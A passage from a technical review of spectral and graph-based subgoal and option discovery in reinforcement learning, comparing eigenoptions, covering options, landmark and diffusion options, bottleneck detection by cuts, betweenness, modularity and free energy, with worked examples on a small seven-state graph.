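| From 6 to 1 | 26.7 | 20.2 |
| From 2 to 1 | 5.3 | 11.0 |

Crossing between the triangles becomes faster, but finding the other corner of the same triangle takes twice as long, because the walker keeps leaving for the doorway. The effect is worse in a large room, where the walker needs many single moves to reach a far corner and choosing the option even once would undo them all.

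A small set of eigenoptions has the opposite problem. With the two from the second eigenvector, a walker that starts at state 1 makes 20 decisions on average before it stops at the doorway, compared with 9 using single moves alone. The options carry it back and forth between the corners, and it can stop at the doorway only by making a single move from state 3 or 4. Adding more eigenoptions helps because they stop in other places and travel different distances.

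Adding options that lead to arbitrary states can slow exploration. Machado and colleagues also tried options that led to randomly chosen states, adding them in 24 sequences. Most sequences raised the diffusion time by several orders of magnitude until the agent had an option for nearly every state. When agents with 64 options learned to reach a goal, no run with random options performed nearly as well as those with eigenoptions.

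Diffusion time describes an agent that never learns to avoid an unhelpful option, so it exaggerates the harm to an agent that does learn. But a learning agent also starts out choosing more or less at random. Jong and colleagues gave an agent the four correct doorways as subgoals and let it learn the routes to them while it learned the task, and it did much worse than plain Q-learning. They attributed this to how it explored at the start rather than to its half-learned routes.

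### Covering options

Jinnai, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Discovering Options for Exploration by Minimizing Cover Time*, use only the second eigenvector, but they compute it repeatedly. Their algorithm finds the states with the highest and lowest values and creates an option from each to the other. Each option has a single start state and a single end state, so it amounts to a new edge in the task graph. The algorithm adds this edge, recomputes the eigenvector and repeats until it has enough options.

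In the seven-state graph, the first edge joins a left corner to a right corner, say 1 to 6, and raises the second eigenvalue λ₂ from 0.121 to 0.320. The extremes of the new eigenvector are 2 and 5, so the next edge joins those and, like the first, bypasses the doorway.

The purpose is to reduce the cover time, the expected number of steps a random walk needs to visit every state, starting from the worst possible state. If every step costs the same, the expected cost of finding a hidden goal by random walk is at most that cost times the cover time. Finding the edges that reduce the cover time most is very hard, so Jinnai and colleagues work with an upper bound that Broder and Karlin proved. For a graph with n states,

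cover time ≤ (n² ln n / λ₂) × (1 + o(1))

where the last factor approaches 1 as n grows. A larger λ₂ gives a smaller bound. Their theorem says that one round of the algorithm improves the bound to

(n² ln n / (λ₂ + F)) × (1 + o(1)), with F = (vᵢ − vⱼ)² / (6/(λ₃ − λ₂) + 3/2)

Here vᵢ and vⱼ are the highest and lowest values of the eigenvector, scaled so that its squared values add up to 1. F is large when vᵢ and vⱼ are far apart and λ₃ is well above λ₂, so a graph with one clear bottleneck gains the most. The theorem assumes that the walker picks each of a state's edges with equal probability and that λ₂ is not a repeated eigenvalue. If it is repeated, as in a ring, no single new edge can raise it.

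The theorem guarantees only a better bound on the cover time. Jinnai and colleagues note that adding an edge can even lengthen the cover time itself, an effect related to Braess's paradox, in which a new road slows traffic. The proof also relies on a result by Ghosh and Boyd about D − W, whose second eigenvalue never falls when the graph gains an edge. The cover-time bound uses the normalised Laplacian, whose second eigenvalue can fall. For example, joining two tips of a star with three tips lowers its normalised λ₂ from 1 to 0.77. The theorem does not apply to the star, because its λ₂ is repeated, but the example shows that the result for D − W does not automatically hold for the normalised Laplacian.

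The guaranteed gain is also usually small compared with the actual gain. For the seven-state graph and D − W, F is 0.13, so λ₂ must rise from 0.268 to at least 0.398, but joining states 1 and 6 raises it to 0.786.

Jinnai and colleagues measured the cover time in four rooms after adding eight options of each type:

| Options | λ₂ | Expected cover time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.023 | 1,095 |
| Eigenoptions | 0.054 | 696 |
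| Covering options | 0.065 | 672 |

If the grid has the usual 104 states, the bound on cover time without options is about 2.2 million steps, some 2,000 times the measured cover time. With covering options, the bound falls by 65% and the measured cover time by 39%. The bound gets the direction of the change right but is a poor guide to its size. Covering options beat eigenoptions by only 3%.

They also tested agents in six tasks, including the taxi task, the Towers of Hanoi and a car race on a grid. Agents with covering options learned at least as fast as those with eigenoptions. In a large maze, agents that created covering options as they went along reliably found the goal, while an agent with only single moves never found it.

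### Why the two comparisons disagree

In their comparison, Jinnai and colleagues restricted eigenoptions so that each could start only at the opposite end of its eigenvector. In *Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation* (2023), Machado, Barreto and colleagues used the original version, which can start almost anywhere, and got a different result.

Agents learned ten tasks in the four rooms, each with a random start and goal. They learned values only for single moves and used options only when they explored, which was on 5% of their decisions. Four eigenoptions were enough to speed up learning, and they did not slow it in any task. Covering options did not improve learning in any task, probably because an agent can use a covering option only if it happens to be in the option's one starting state, explores at that moment and picks the option over the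 single moves.

To find out which difference mattered, they built two hybrids. One was a covering option that could start anywhere, and the other was an eigenoption with a single starting state. They measured diffusion time in decisions, so an option counted as one decision however long it ran. Both design choices made a difference:

- Options that can start anywhere eventually gave a lower diffusion time, but a small number of them made things worse. The agent kept returning to the few states where they ended.
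- Using several eigenvectors of the original graph worked better than recomputing the second eigenvector after each new edge.

A single pair of covering options lowered the median diffusion time because most journeys became shorter. But with a few eigenoptions, the average diffusion time was very high because some states had become almost impossible to reach.

Another weakness of covering options was that they substantially raised the average diffusion time when agents learned M from their own experience instead of receiving the full graph. The agents rarely used a new option, so their estimate of M hardly changed and the next round produced a similar option. Eigenoptions performed well in the same test because several come from one estimate of M. Jinnai and colleagues' theorem does not apply to this failure because it assumes that the new edge is already in the graph when the algorithm recomputes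 the eigenvector.

### Aiming for the middle of each region

In *Successor Options*, Tomar, Ramesh and Ravindran (2019) argue that the agent should head for landmarks rather than bottlenecks or far ends. A landmark is a typical state of a well-connected region, from which the agent can easily reach the rest of the region. Two states in the same room have similar rows in M, because a walker starting from either one goes on to visit similar places. The method therefore groups the rows with k-means clustering and, for each cluster, picks the state whose row is closest in direction to the cluster's centre. The number of clusters sets the number of options.

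To reach a landmark g, the agent rewards itself with M(g, s′) − M(g, s) for each move from s to s′. This is the eigenoption reward with a row of M in place of the eigenvector. The agent moves towards the states that a walker starting at g would visit most, and it stops where M(g, s) peaks.

Whether a doorway becomes a target depends on the number of clusters. With two clusters in the seven-state graph, each triangle gets a landmark. The doorway d is equally close to both triangles, so it is assigned to one arbitrarily. With three clusters, the tightest grouping puts d in its own cluster, which makes it a landmark. In a building with large rooms, an extra cluster would more likely divide a room than isolate a doorway. In Tomar and colleagues' maps of four gridworlds, the landmarks lie in the middle of regions and are more evenly spread than the end points of eigenoptions, several of which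 often coincide.

When agents chose options as often as single moves, they spent most of their time near the landmarks, which kept them from exploring even when the landmarks were well placed. Tomar and colleagues therefore had agents choose one option for every 15 single moves in the two smaller grids and one for every 50 in the larger ones. A refined version used more single moves after an option that led into a large cluster. Over 500 random pairs of start and goal, this version learned fastest in all four grids. The eigenoption agents used the fixed ratio without this refinement, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from the choice of landmarks.

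For exploration, the middle of a region may not be the best place to stop. *Successor Feature Landmarks for Long-Horizon Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compares landmarks from clustering with a rule that adds a landmark whenever the agent is far enough from the existing ones. The rule tends to choose states at the edge of the explored area. In a four-room environment, its landmarks were 6.72 steps apart on average, compared with 5.72 for clustering. In a three-room task, agents reached the goal in 75.0% of attempts with the rule and 35.6% with clustering. The paper attributes most of this gain to the records the agent can keep about each landmark over time, so the distance between landmarks may have contributed little.

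### Using the whole spectrum

*Option Discovery in the Absence of Rewards with Manifold Analysis* (Bar, Talmon and Meir, 2020) combines all the eigenvectors into one score per state. For a walker that starts at the state, the score adds up the squared differences between its probability of being at each state after t steps and its long-run probability of being there. The walker stays put with probability one half at each step. A high score means the walker has not yet spread out much. Apart from a constant, the score equals the state's average squared diffusion distance from all states, where the diffusion distance between two states measures how differently walkers from each spread after t steps. Every local peak of the score becomes the target of an option, which can start anywhere and follows the shortest route.

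In the seven-state graph, the choice of t decides whether the doorway is a target:

| State | Score at t = 1 | Score at t = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 5 and 6 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| d | 0.21 | 0.01 |

After one step, a walker that starts at the doorway d is either still there or at one of its two neighbours, so d scores higher than 3 and 4 and is a peak. After four steps, the walker's probability has spread into both triangles, and d has the lowest score. A larger t smooths away peaks that come from a state's immediate surroundings.

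In four rooms with t = 4, Bar and colleagues found 20 targets, including room corners and doorways, which fits 16 corners and 4 doorways. With t = 13, they found 15. In a maze, the targets were the ends of corridors. When they added a wind that blew the agent downwards a third of the time, the targets moved to the upper parts of the rooms, which the wind made harder to reach. They don't report how many of the targets are bottlenecks.

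They compared the typical number of steps between two states for a random walker with each type of option. These are the medians with t = 4:

| Task | States | Diffusion options | Eigenoptions | Covering options | No options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 192 | 217 | 301 | 361 | 565 |
| Maze | 148 | 282 | 446 | 525 | 1,280 |
| Four rooms | 104 | 147 | 160 | 179 | 487 |

Diffusion options did best in all three environments, and agents also learned fastest with them. The advantage was large in the maze, where the ends of the corridors are natural places to look, and small in the four rooms. The ring has no bottleneck, so dividing its graph into clusters isn't useful, but diffusion options still made it easier to explore.

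Bar and colleagues also explain why eigenoptions lead away from bottlenecks. The further a state's value in the eigenvector is from 0, the longer a random walker starting there needs for an even chance of reaching states with values near 0. If the graph has two regions, the states near 0 lie between them. The extremes of the second eigenvector are the hardest places from which to find the bottleneck by chance, and going to them helps an agent that rarely reaches them otherwise.

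### Exploration, planning and reuse

For exploration, the evidence favours heading for the far ends, as long as the agent has options from several eigenvectors and can start them almost anywhere. A doorway option gets the agent into the next room, but tends to bring it back before it has seen much of that room. An agent with only a few options should use them rarely, as Tomar and colleagues did, whichever target it chooses.

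Once the agent has found the goal, it also has to pass the value of the goal back to earlier states, which researchers call credit assignment. *A Study of Value-Aware Eigenoptions* (Kotamreddy and Machado, 2025) tested whether eigenoptions help with this. Earlier agents had used eigenoptions only to explore, but these agents also learned a value for each option, so they could choose options that had led to reward before. When the eigenoptions were computed in advance, this "value-aware" use led to faster learning than exploration alone in nearly all the layouts of four and nine rooms. Value-aware eigenoptions also beat doorway options with learned values. That comparison may have favoured the eigenoptions, because Kotamreddy and Machado tuned the number of eigenoptions but gave the doorway agents every doorway option.

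To isolate credit assignment, they let agents practise with single moves only. After each move, an agent also updated the value of every option that would have made the same move. At the end of each episode, they tested how quickly the agent reached the goal when it could use the options. Agents with eigenoptions improved faster at first than agents with doorway options, but took longer to give up unnecessarily long routes.

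The seven-state graph shows how such a detour arises. The shortest route from 1 to 4 takes three steps. An agent follows this route if it takes the doorway option to d and then makes one more move. The eigenoption takes it through 4 to a far corner, so it has to come back, for a total of five steps. The doorway lies on most shortest routes between other states, while a corner lies on none.

This advantage matters most in planning, where the agent works out a route in advance from a model of the task. Poor options add some computation for a planning agent, but it doesn't have to follow them, so doorway options can't trap it as they trap a random walker. Solway and colleagues' analysis of optimal hierarchies also favours bottlenecks for planning. The 2025 study's results are more mixed, since its agents learned by trial and error and eigenoptions were often competitive.

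Learning the values of options while still discovering new ones can slow an agent down. Kotamreddy and Machado let agents create a new eigenoption every 1,000 steps. In four rooms, agents that learned option values did better than agents that only explored with the options. In nine rooms, the averages were similar because a few runs went very badly. In those runs, the agent came close to the goal but then chose an option that carried it away before it had made enough single moves to get there. Overestimating an option's value does more damage than overestimating a single move's, because the agent follows the option for many steps.

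When the agent must reuse its options across tasks, the right target depends on where the goals are likely to be. Machado and colleagues tested this in their 2017 paper by moving the start and the goal around the four rooms. Agents with 64 eigenoptions learned faster than agents with the four doorway options when the goal was far from a doorway, but the gap narrowed when the goal was near one. The comparison is uneven because the agents had different numbers of options, but the pattern fits the rest of the evidence. A few doorway options cover the shared part of the tasks if most of them involve crossing between rooms. If the goals can be anywhere, the agent also needs options that end inside the rooms, which eigenoptions and diffusion options provide without information about the goals.

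## When does the second eigenvector miss the bottleneck, and what finds it instead?

Every connected graph has a second eigenvector, whether or not the task has a bottleneck. Its values always include positive and negative numbers, so splitting the states at zero or making a sweep cut always returns an answer. That answer can be wrong because of the graph's shape or how the agent collected its data, or because the bottleneck depends on something the graph leaves out, such as rewards.

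### A corridor can pass for two rooms

In a corridor of seven states with every edge of weight 1, the second eigenvector has the values 1, 0.87, 0.5, 0, −0.5, −0.87 and −1, so it crosses zero at the middle state, as it does at the doorway d. The second eigenvalue λ₂ is 0.134, close to the 0.121 of the two triangles. The best split has an NCut of 0.343, higher than the 0.254 at the doorway, but the NCut falls as the corridor gets longer. In a corridor of 100 squares, cutting the middle edge gives an NCut of 0.02, which is below the limit of 0.05 that Şimşek, Wolfe and Barto set.

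The ratio of the third eigenvalue to the second, λ₃/λ₂, is a better guide. In the corridor, λ₃ is 0.50 and the ratio is 3.7. In the two triangles, λ₃ is 0.77 and the ratio is 6.4. For a corridor of n states, the ratio is 2 + 2 cos(π/(n − 1)), which stays below 4 however long the corridor is. Narrowing a doorway can raise the ratio without limit. If the two edges at d have weight 0.01, the ratio is about 600.

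A task can have a bottleneck even when the ratio is low, because a task with several rooms has several small eigenvalues. The agent then has to look for a large gap between later eigenvalues. If it finds none, it is probably better off without subgoals, because options that don't fit a task's structure can slow learning, as Klissarov and colleagues point out.

### Four rooms in a ring

Suppose four identical rooms, A, B, C and D, form a ring. Each room has four states that all connect to one another, and a single edge joins each room to the next. The five smallest eigenvalues of I − T are 0, 0.104, 0.104, 0.232 and 1. The gap after the fourth correctly indicates four rooms, but the second-smallest eigenvalue, 0.104, has two independent eigenvectors, and any mixture of them is an equally valid "second eigenvector".

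One mixture is positive in A and B and negative in C and D, so it changes sign at two doors. Another is near 1 in A and −1 in C, and crosses zero in the middle of B and D, so splitting it at zero cuts through both of those rooms. A sweep cut is safer because it tries every threshold and finds the one that separates A from the other rooms. That split has an NCut of 0.190, compared with 0.143 for the best split, which puts two rooms on each side. Which mixture a program returns depends on rounding errors or small chance variations in the agent's data.

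Using both eigenvectors together solves this. If each state's values in the two eigenvectors are its coordinates on a plane, the four rooms lie at the corners of a square. Choosing a different mixture of the eigenvectors only rotates the square, so a clustering algorithm finds the same four groups. The four-room grid that appears throughout this literature is also a ring, but its rooms differ slightly in size, so the two eigenvalues are not exactly tied.

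### Small rooms beside long halls

A balanced cut can have a lower NCut than the cut at the door. Suppose a room of five states, all connected to one another, opens onto a corridor of 40 squares. Cutting at the door or anywhere along the corridor removes one edge, so NCut is lowest where the split is most even. The door has an NCut of 0.060, and the best split, 14 or 15 squares down the corridor, has 0.040. A second round of splitting doesn't help much, because it still cuts one or two squares past the door.

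Here the problem is NCut itself, since even an exact search for the lowest NCut would cut the graph in the wrong place. *Fundamental Limitations of Spectral Clustering* (Nadler and Galun, 2006) shows that dividing a long, thin cluster can give a lower NCut than separating it from a compact one, and that the first few eigenvectors can fail when clusters differ greatly in size and density.

In other graphs a good cut exists, but the second eigenvector misses it. *On the Quality of Spectral Separators* (Guattery and Miller, 1998) describes a graph like two parallel corridors. A wall separates them for the first half of their length, and in the second half every square opens onto the one beside it. Cutting just two edges where the wall ends, one in each corridor, would split the graph evenly. But the second eigenvector of D − W is positive in one corridor and negative in the other, so splitting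 at zero cuts every opening between them, and the number of openings grows with the length.

A sweep cut avoids this failure because it also checks the split that separates one of the walled-off arms, which cuts only one edge. However, Guattery and Miller also constructed graphs where the best split in the sweep is poor and using any fixed number of extra eigenvectors does no better.

In practice, an agent can handle uneven regions by cutting small local graphs, as L-Cut does. If it has recently visited only the small room and the first few squares of the corridor, the far end of the corridor doesn't affect the cut.

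### One-way moves and uneven data

The link between the second eigenvector and cuts depends on a symmetric W, so it fails if some moves have no reverse, such as dropping through a trapdoor. Chung proposed a directed Laplacian for this case in 2005. Bouvrie and Maggioni (2012), in *Multiscale Markov Decision Problems*, used it to find bottlenecks:

L = I − ½ (Φ^(1/2) T Φ^(-1/2) + Φ^(-1/2) Tᵀ Φ^(1/2))

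Φ is a diagonal matrix whose entries are the share of time a walker spends in each state in the long run. The formula defines an undirected graph in which the weight of the edge between two states is the average of the long-run traffic in each direction. L is the symmetric normalised Laplacian of that graph, so its eigenvalues are real.

The NCut of the new graph is still the sum of the two probabilities of crossing the cut in one step. This holds because, in the long run, a walker enters any region as often as it leaves, so the averaged traffic across the cut equals the actual traffic in each direction. For the agent that always moves clockwise around four states, the new graph is a plain ring.

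The formula also fails when the graph has a true trapdoor. If the walker in the seven-state graph can move from 3 to d and from d to 4 but not back, it eventually ends up in the right triangle for good. The long-run frequencies on the left are then zero, and the formula divides by zero. Bouvrie and Maggioni add a "teleport" term: at each step, the walker jumps to a random state with a small probability η. With η = 0.05, the walker spends 13% of its time in the left triangle, and the cut with the lowest NCut, 0.16, falls between 3 and the doorway. With η = 0.01, it spends only 3% of its time there. The user's choice of η therefore affects how much the states before the trapdoor count.

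Their algorithm makes sweep cuts along several eigenvectors and keeps the cut with the lowest conductance. It compares the states that the cut edges touch on each side and takes the smaller set as bottlenecks. It then repeats the procedure on each part. The bottlenecks become the states of a smaller decision problem, where each action means following a policy inside a region until the agent reaches a bottleneck. The agent solves this smaller problem first and uses the solution to help solve the original one. If the regions stay small at every level, the computation needed for each round of planning grows only slightly faster than the number of states.

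The weights come from T, so the bottlenecks depend on the policy the agent followed. Bouvrie and Maggioni distinguish geometric bottlenecks, which a random walk reveals, from problem bottlenecks, which appear when the agent follows a policy that already leads to the goal. Both can be useful, but an agent needs the geometric kind for subgoals that serve many tasks. Uneven data can also create false bottlenecks, as L-Cut's short random walks do in an open room. If the data include no moves across the middle, the graph splits into two components.

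Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability-Aware Laplacian Representation in Reinforcement Learning*, varied how evenly their data covered a maze. Moderate unevenness did little harm to the learned eigenvectors or to agents that used them, but performance fell when the data were so uneven that the graph became disconnected.

### Several agents

When several agents act together, each state must include every agent's position. On a map with 100 squares, one agent has 100 states, two have about 10,000 and three have about a million.

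Suppose two agents wander around the seven-state graph, moving at the same time and sharing squares freely. The bottleneck remains in the larger graph of 49 joint states, and λ₂ is 0.121, the same as for one agent. This eigenvalue occurs twice, because one eigenvector shows which side the first agent is on and another shows the same for the second. An agent with the full graph could use both eigenvectors, as in the ring of rooms.

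In practice, agents see only a sample of the task graph. In *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*, Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025) adapted the local method of Şimşek and colleagues to teams and tested it on a simple map with one bottleneck. The agents explored at random for a million steps. Every five episodes, the program built a graph of what they had seen, split it with the second eigenvector and added to the scores of the edges it cut. The bottleneck's score stood out clearly with one agent and less clearly with two, and with three the method no longer found the bottleneck. Computing time grew exponentially from one to four agents.

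Molinghen and Lenaerts attribute the failure to sparse connections in the sampled graphs, since a team seldom returns to the same joint state within an episode. A walk that never revisits a state produces a graph that is a single path, and the cut falls near the middle of that path, whether or not a bottleneck is there. They tested only one graph method on one small map, but the growth in the number of joint states would affect any method that treats each one as a separate node.

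This matters because they were looking for subgoals that bring no reward. In their main test, a grid game, an agent must stand in a laser beam so that its teammates can pass, and the game gives no reward for this. Two methods that choose subgoals using estimated rewards, MASER and HAVEN, did no better there than a standard team-learning algorithm without subgoals. A graph method does not need the reward, so it could in principle find the crossing if it could handle the number of states.

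A later paper, *Inter-Agent Relative Representations for Multi-Agent Option Discovery* (Steleac, Sridharan and Abel, 2025), shrinks the graph before learning its eigenvectors. It replaces the joint state with a short list of numbers that measure how far apart the agents are on each feature, such as their row or column. It then learns the Laplacian eigenvectors of this smaller representation and trains joint options to move toward states with higher eigenvector values. These options align the agents, for example by gathering them in the same column.

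In a foraging game with four agents and in the cooking game Overcooked, teams with these options did better than teams using the same learning algorithm without them. Options from the raw joint states sometimes made foraging worse, probably because they drove the agents to the edges of the state space. The new options are patterns of coordination, and the method does not search for doorways. It requires agents to share information and to start a joint option only when the whole team agrees.

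### Rewards that work like walls

The graph omits rewards by design. Machado and colleagues presented this as an advantage of eigenoptions, because the same options can serve many tasks. But an area with high penalties can confine an agent as effectively as a wall, and the second eigenvector does not reflect those penalties.

The default representation, which Piray and Daw introduced in neuroscience, adds this information. Tse, Chandrasekar and Machado (2025), in *Reward-Aware Proto-Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how an agent can learn it and what its eigenvectors contain. Its matrix is

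Z = (diag(e^(−r/c)) − T)⁻¹

where r lists the reward at each state, T describes a default policy such as a random walk, and c is a positive constant. The theory assumes that the agent pays a price for departing from the default policy, and c sets that price. The entry Z(s, j) adds up all the paths from s to j, weighting each by its probability and by e raised to its total reward divided by c. A path through a costly area therefore counts for very little.

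If every state has the same negative reward, Z has the same eigenvectors as the successor representation M. The diagonal matrix is then a constant k times the identity, so an eigenvector of T with eigenvalue μ is an eigenvector of Z with eigenvalue 1/(k − μ). Z also equals γM, with discount factor γ = 1/k. Tse and colleagues used a reward of −1 per step and c = 1.3, which gives a discount factor of 0.46.

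A three-by-three grid shows how the task graph and Z differ when rewards vary. The middle squares of the top and bottom rows each carry a penalty of −20, so the only way to cross from the left column to the right without a penalty is through the centre. The penalties don't change the task graph, where two patterns tie for the second eigenvector, one dividing left from right and the other top from bottom. In Z, paths through the penalty squares almost vanish, because each visit multiplies their weight by about 2 × 10⁻⁷. The top–bottom pattern therefore ranks lower, and the second eigenvector is the left–right pattern alone, which is zero at the centre square.

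Tse and colleagues used only the top eigenvector and did not look for bottlenecks. In this small grid, that eigenvector is positive on all the low-penalty squares and doesn't mark the passage. Their tests used four gridworlds where the shortest route to the goal crossed a high-penalty area. Agents that received extra reward for moving toward higher values of the top eigenvector of Z earned significantly more than those that did the same with the eigenvector of M. Options from Z also avoided the high-penalty areas, although agents that used them visited slightly fewer states.

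However, the exponentials can make the computation numerically unstable, and the agent has to recompute Z if the rewards along the way change. If all states have the same reward, Tse and colleagues suggest that M may be the better choice.

*The Terminal Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (Esterhuysen and Jonsson, 2026) uses the columns of a matrix instead of eigenvectors. Each column corresponds to a state where the task can end, and its values measure how easily an agent can reach that state from every other state, given the rewards on the way. An agent can get there by moving to states with higher values, and the method works even when some moves are one-way. It was competitive with M and Z in tests of exploration, option discovery and transfer. But each column guides the agent towards only one end state, so it can't replace a split of the graph into regions.

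### Distances that mislead

Researchers also use Laplacian eigenvectors to measure the distance between two states. They use each state's values in the first few eigenvectors as its coordinates and reward an agent for reducing its distance to the goal. Wang and colleagues found that this distance can grow while the agent is walking towards the goal.

The cause is that every eigenvector counts equally in the distance, although the second describes the whole task and the later ones describe small local differences. If we use all the eigenvectors of D − W, each scaled to length 1, every pair of different states is exactly √2 apart, so the distance is useless.

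Wang and colleagues divide each eigenvector by the square root of its eigenvalue, so the slowest patterns count most. With all the eigenvectors, the squared distance between two states is proportional to the commute time, the average number of steps a random walker takes to go from one to the other and back. In the seven-state graph, the commute time is 10.7 steps between states 1 and 2 and 42.7 between states 1 and 4. In two gridworlds and two continuous mazes, agents rewarded with the new distance reached the same performance in fewer than half as many steps. Ten eigenvectors were enough in a maze with more than 300 states.

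They also used the distance to look for bottlenecks. They added up each state's distances to all the others and treated states with low totals, which they define as central, as bottlenecks. (They write that they selected the states with the lowest centrality, which contradicts this definition.) On their maps, the selected states lay where many paths pass. In the seven-state graph, the doorway has the lowest total, 7.2, followed by its neighbours with 7.3.

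The test fails when the regions differ in size. If a room of ten connected states replaces the right-hand triangle, the doorway's total is 14.4, while every state in the large room totals 10.0 or less. The sweep cut still finds that doorway. Rescaling an eigenvector doesn't change the order of its values, so it doesn't affect the cut. The method also assumes that every move has a reverse.

### Betweenness

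Betweenness counts the shortest paths that pass through a state, without dividing the graph into regions. Şimşek and Barto define subgoals as the local maxima of betweenness, the states that score at least as high as all their neighbours. They argue that a doorway is useful because it lies between many starting points and destinations, and that cutting a graph captures this only indirectly.

This definition covers cases that a cut does not. Noughts and crosses has no regions to separate, but betweenness still has peaks. Şimşek and Barto counted only the paths that end in a win, and betweenness was highest at a position where the player could set up a fork, a double threat that wins on the next turn. Betweenness can also take costs into account. In the grid with costly squares, where L-Cut found almost nothing, betweenness peaked at the two low-cost passages.

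Betweenness also fails on a long corridor. The middle state of the seven-state corridor has a count of 9 and its neighbours have 8, the same as the doorway d and its neighbours. Every graph has a state with the highest betweenness, so this method also always returns a subgoal. Şimşek and Barto might not call the corridor result an error, since the middle of a corridor is on the way to many places.

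Computing betweenness takes time proportional to the number of states times the number of edges, or about 200 million operations for a grid of 10,000 squares. Şimşek and Barto also tried a version that takes less computation. It builds a graph from every 1,000 moves and uses L-Cut's voting rule to select states that are often local maxima of betweenness. This version worked in a grid with six rooms and in the grid where some squares carry a penalty. When agents had the full graph, those with options for reaching the peaks learned 100 tasks much faster than those with only single moves, and the same number of random subgoals helped much less. Having the full graph is a large advantage, so these results support defining subgoals as betweenness peaks more than they support a method of finding those peaks.

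### Modularity

Evans and Şimşek (2023), in *Creating Multi-Level Skill Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning*, look for groups of states at several scales at once. They use modularity, a standard measure from network science:

modularity = Σ (eᵢ − ρ aᵢ²)

The sum runs over the groups. In the usual form, eᵢ is the share of all edge weight that lies inside group i, aᵢ is the group's share of the total volume, and ρ sets how strongly the measure penalises large groups.

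Dividing any graph in two raises its modularity exactly when the NCut of the split is below ρ. The seven-state graph, for example, has a modularity of 1 − ρ when undivided and 0.875 − 0.508ρ when split at the edge 3–d. The split scores higher when ρ is above 0.254, which is its NCut. Evans and Şimşek set ρ to 0.05, the same value Şimşek and colleagues had used as their limit on the NCut.

The lower levels of the hierarchy are new. The Louvain algorithm starts with each state in its own group and moves states into neighbouring groups as long as the modularity rises. It then treats each group as a single node and repeats the process until the modularity stops rising, with each round giving one level. In a building with several rooms, the third level had one group per room, and the levels below had smaller groups inside the rooms. In the taxi task, the top level separated the passenger's waiting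 places from the states with the passenger on board, and the next level separated the two halves of the grid.

An option takes the agent from one group to the next. It can start only inside the first group and stops when the agent enters the second, so the agent passes through the doorway without having to aim for it. Options at one level call those at the level below.

The algorithm's running time is roughly proportional to the number of edges, so Evans and Şimşek could apply it to an office building with a thousand floors and about a million states. The hierarchy had only eight levels.

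The six test tasks included a maze, an office, the taxi task and the Towers of Hanoi. Agents with the hierarchy learned clearly faster than those with eigenoptions or betweenness options in every task except the Towers of Hanoi, where no options helped much. In an office with 2,537 states, the eigenoption agent did not learn at all.

That failure may come partly from how the options were set up. The eigenoption agent had 64 long options for the whole building, while each modularity option was available only in its own group. Earlier studies found that options available everywhere can keep an agent from exploring. All the agents received options computed from the complete graph. In a separate test in the small building, agents that built the graph as they went learned only slightly more slowly than those that had it from the start.

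### Free energy

Mesbah, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Subgoal Discovery Using a Free Energy Paradigm and State Aggregations*, do not use a graph. Their agent keeps two estimates of how good each action is, one based only on its experience in the current square and one averaged over nearby squares. The average helps in the middle of a room, where the best moves in neighbouring squares are similar. It becomes unreliable beside a doorway because it mixes squares on both sides of a wall, where the best moves differ.

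At each step, the agent selects the estimate with the lower free energy, here a measure of uncertainty. The algorithm counts how often the selection changes when the agent enters a square, and the squares with the highest counts are the bottlenecks. A bottleneck in this sense is a place where experience from nearby stops being useful. Which squares are bottlenecks depends on the goal, because the best moves do. The agent also needs a way to tell which squares are physically close. The amount of computation is proportional to the number of states and to the square of the number of actions.

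In six types of gridworld where a third of all actions failed, the method found doorways and squares around a teleporter after 50 episodes, but it found only some of the doorways in the nine-room grid. When half of all actions failed, it still found bottlenecks on the way to the goal in the grids with two, three and four rooms, after 40 to 80 episodes. Mesbah and colleagues argue that noise is a problem for graph methods, but they compared their method only with counting visits to each state. In their grids, a failed action moves the agent to a neighbouring square, so noise adds no new edges to the graph. They did not test whether agents learn faster with the subgoals.

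| Method | What it treats as a bottleneck | What it needs | Growth in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep cut | A state beside the cut with the lowest NCut | The graph | Cube of the number of states, with a full eigenvector calculation |
| Betweenness | A state on more shortest routes than its neighbours | The graph, and costs if they matter | States × edges |
| Modularity | The border between groups, at any level | The graph | Roughly the number of edges |
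| Free energy | A state where nearby experience stops helping | Rewards and physical distances | States × actions squared |

Mesbah and colleagues compared their maps by eye because, they say, no quantitative criterion exists for ranking such methods. Gridworlds do allow one, because researchers know the doorways in advance. Şimşek and colleagues counted how many of a method's subgoals were doorways or access states, and how many were not. Agreeing on a criterion is harder when definitions of a bottleneck differ. A fork in noughts and crosses, for example, counts as a success for betweenness but has no meaning for a cut. Learning speed is a common measure, and Evans and Şimşek used it to compare several approaches on the same tasks. They did not include options from a sweep cut, however, so their results show that modularity beat eigenoptions, which head for the far ends of the graph, but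 not how modularity compares with the second eigenvector at finding doorways.

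## How is the eigenvector learned when the graph is too large to write down?

Evans and Şimşek could divide a graph of about a million states because the running time of their algorithm grows only with the number of edges. A full eigenvector calculation takes time proportional to the cube of the number of states, or about 10¹⁸ operations for a million states. Programs that compute only the first few eigenvectors of a sparse graph are much faster, but they still need the graph as input.

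An agent that sees images usually can't build a useful task graph. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the screen changes whenever an enemy moves, so the agent almost never sees the same image twice. If every image counts as a separate state, the record of an episode is one long path, which doesn't help find a bottleneck.

A neural network that computes its output from the image doesn't need a list of states. It can also give sensible values to new images that resemble its training images. An agent can use such a network to predict the successor representation and then cut the result, or train the network to compute the eigenvector directly.

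### Cutting a learned successor representation

*Deep Successor Reinforcement Learning* (Kulkarni, Saeedi and colleagues, 2016) takes the first approach. One network turns an image into a list of features. Another predicts the successor features for each action, and learns much as an agent learns the table M. A third rebuilds the image from the features, so the features have to keep enough detail to tell images apart.

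The search for subgoals then has five steps:

1. The agent moves at random until the network's predictions settle.
2. The program collects the predicted successor vectors for a large sample of states.
3. It gives each pair of sampled states a weight that shrinks as the distance between their vectors grows.
4. It finds the cut with a low NCut, as Shi and Malik do for images, and notes which states lie on the cut.
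5. It counts how often each state lies on the cut over many random samples and keeps the k states with the highest counts.

The weights in step 3 measure how similar two states' futures are, so they define a different graph from the task graph. In the seven-state graph with γ = 0.9, the distance between rows of M is 1.2 for states 1 and 3, 2.0 for 3 and d, and 3.5 for 3 and 4. Two states in the same room get a large weight even if no single action leads from one to the other.

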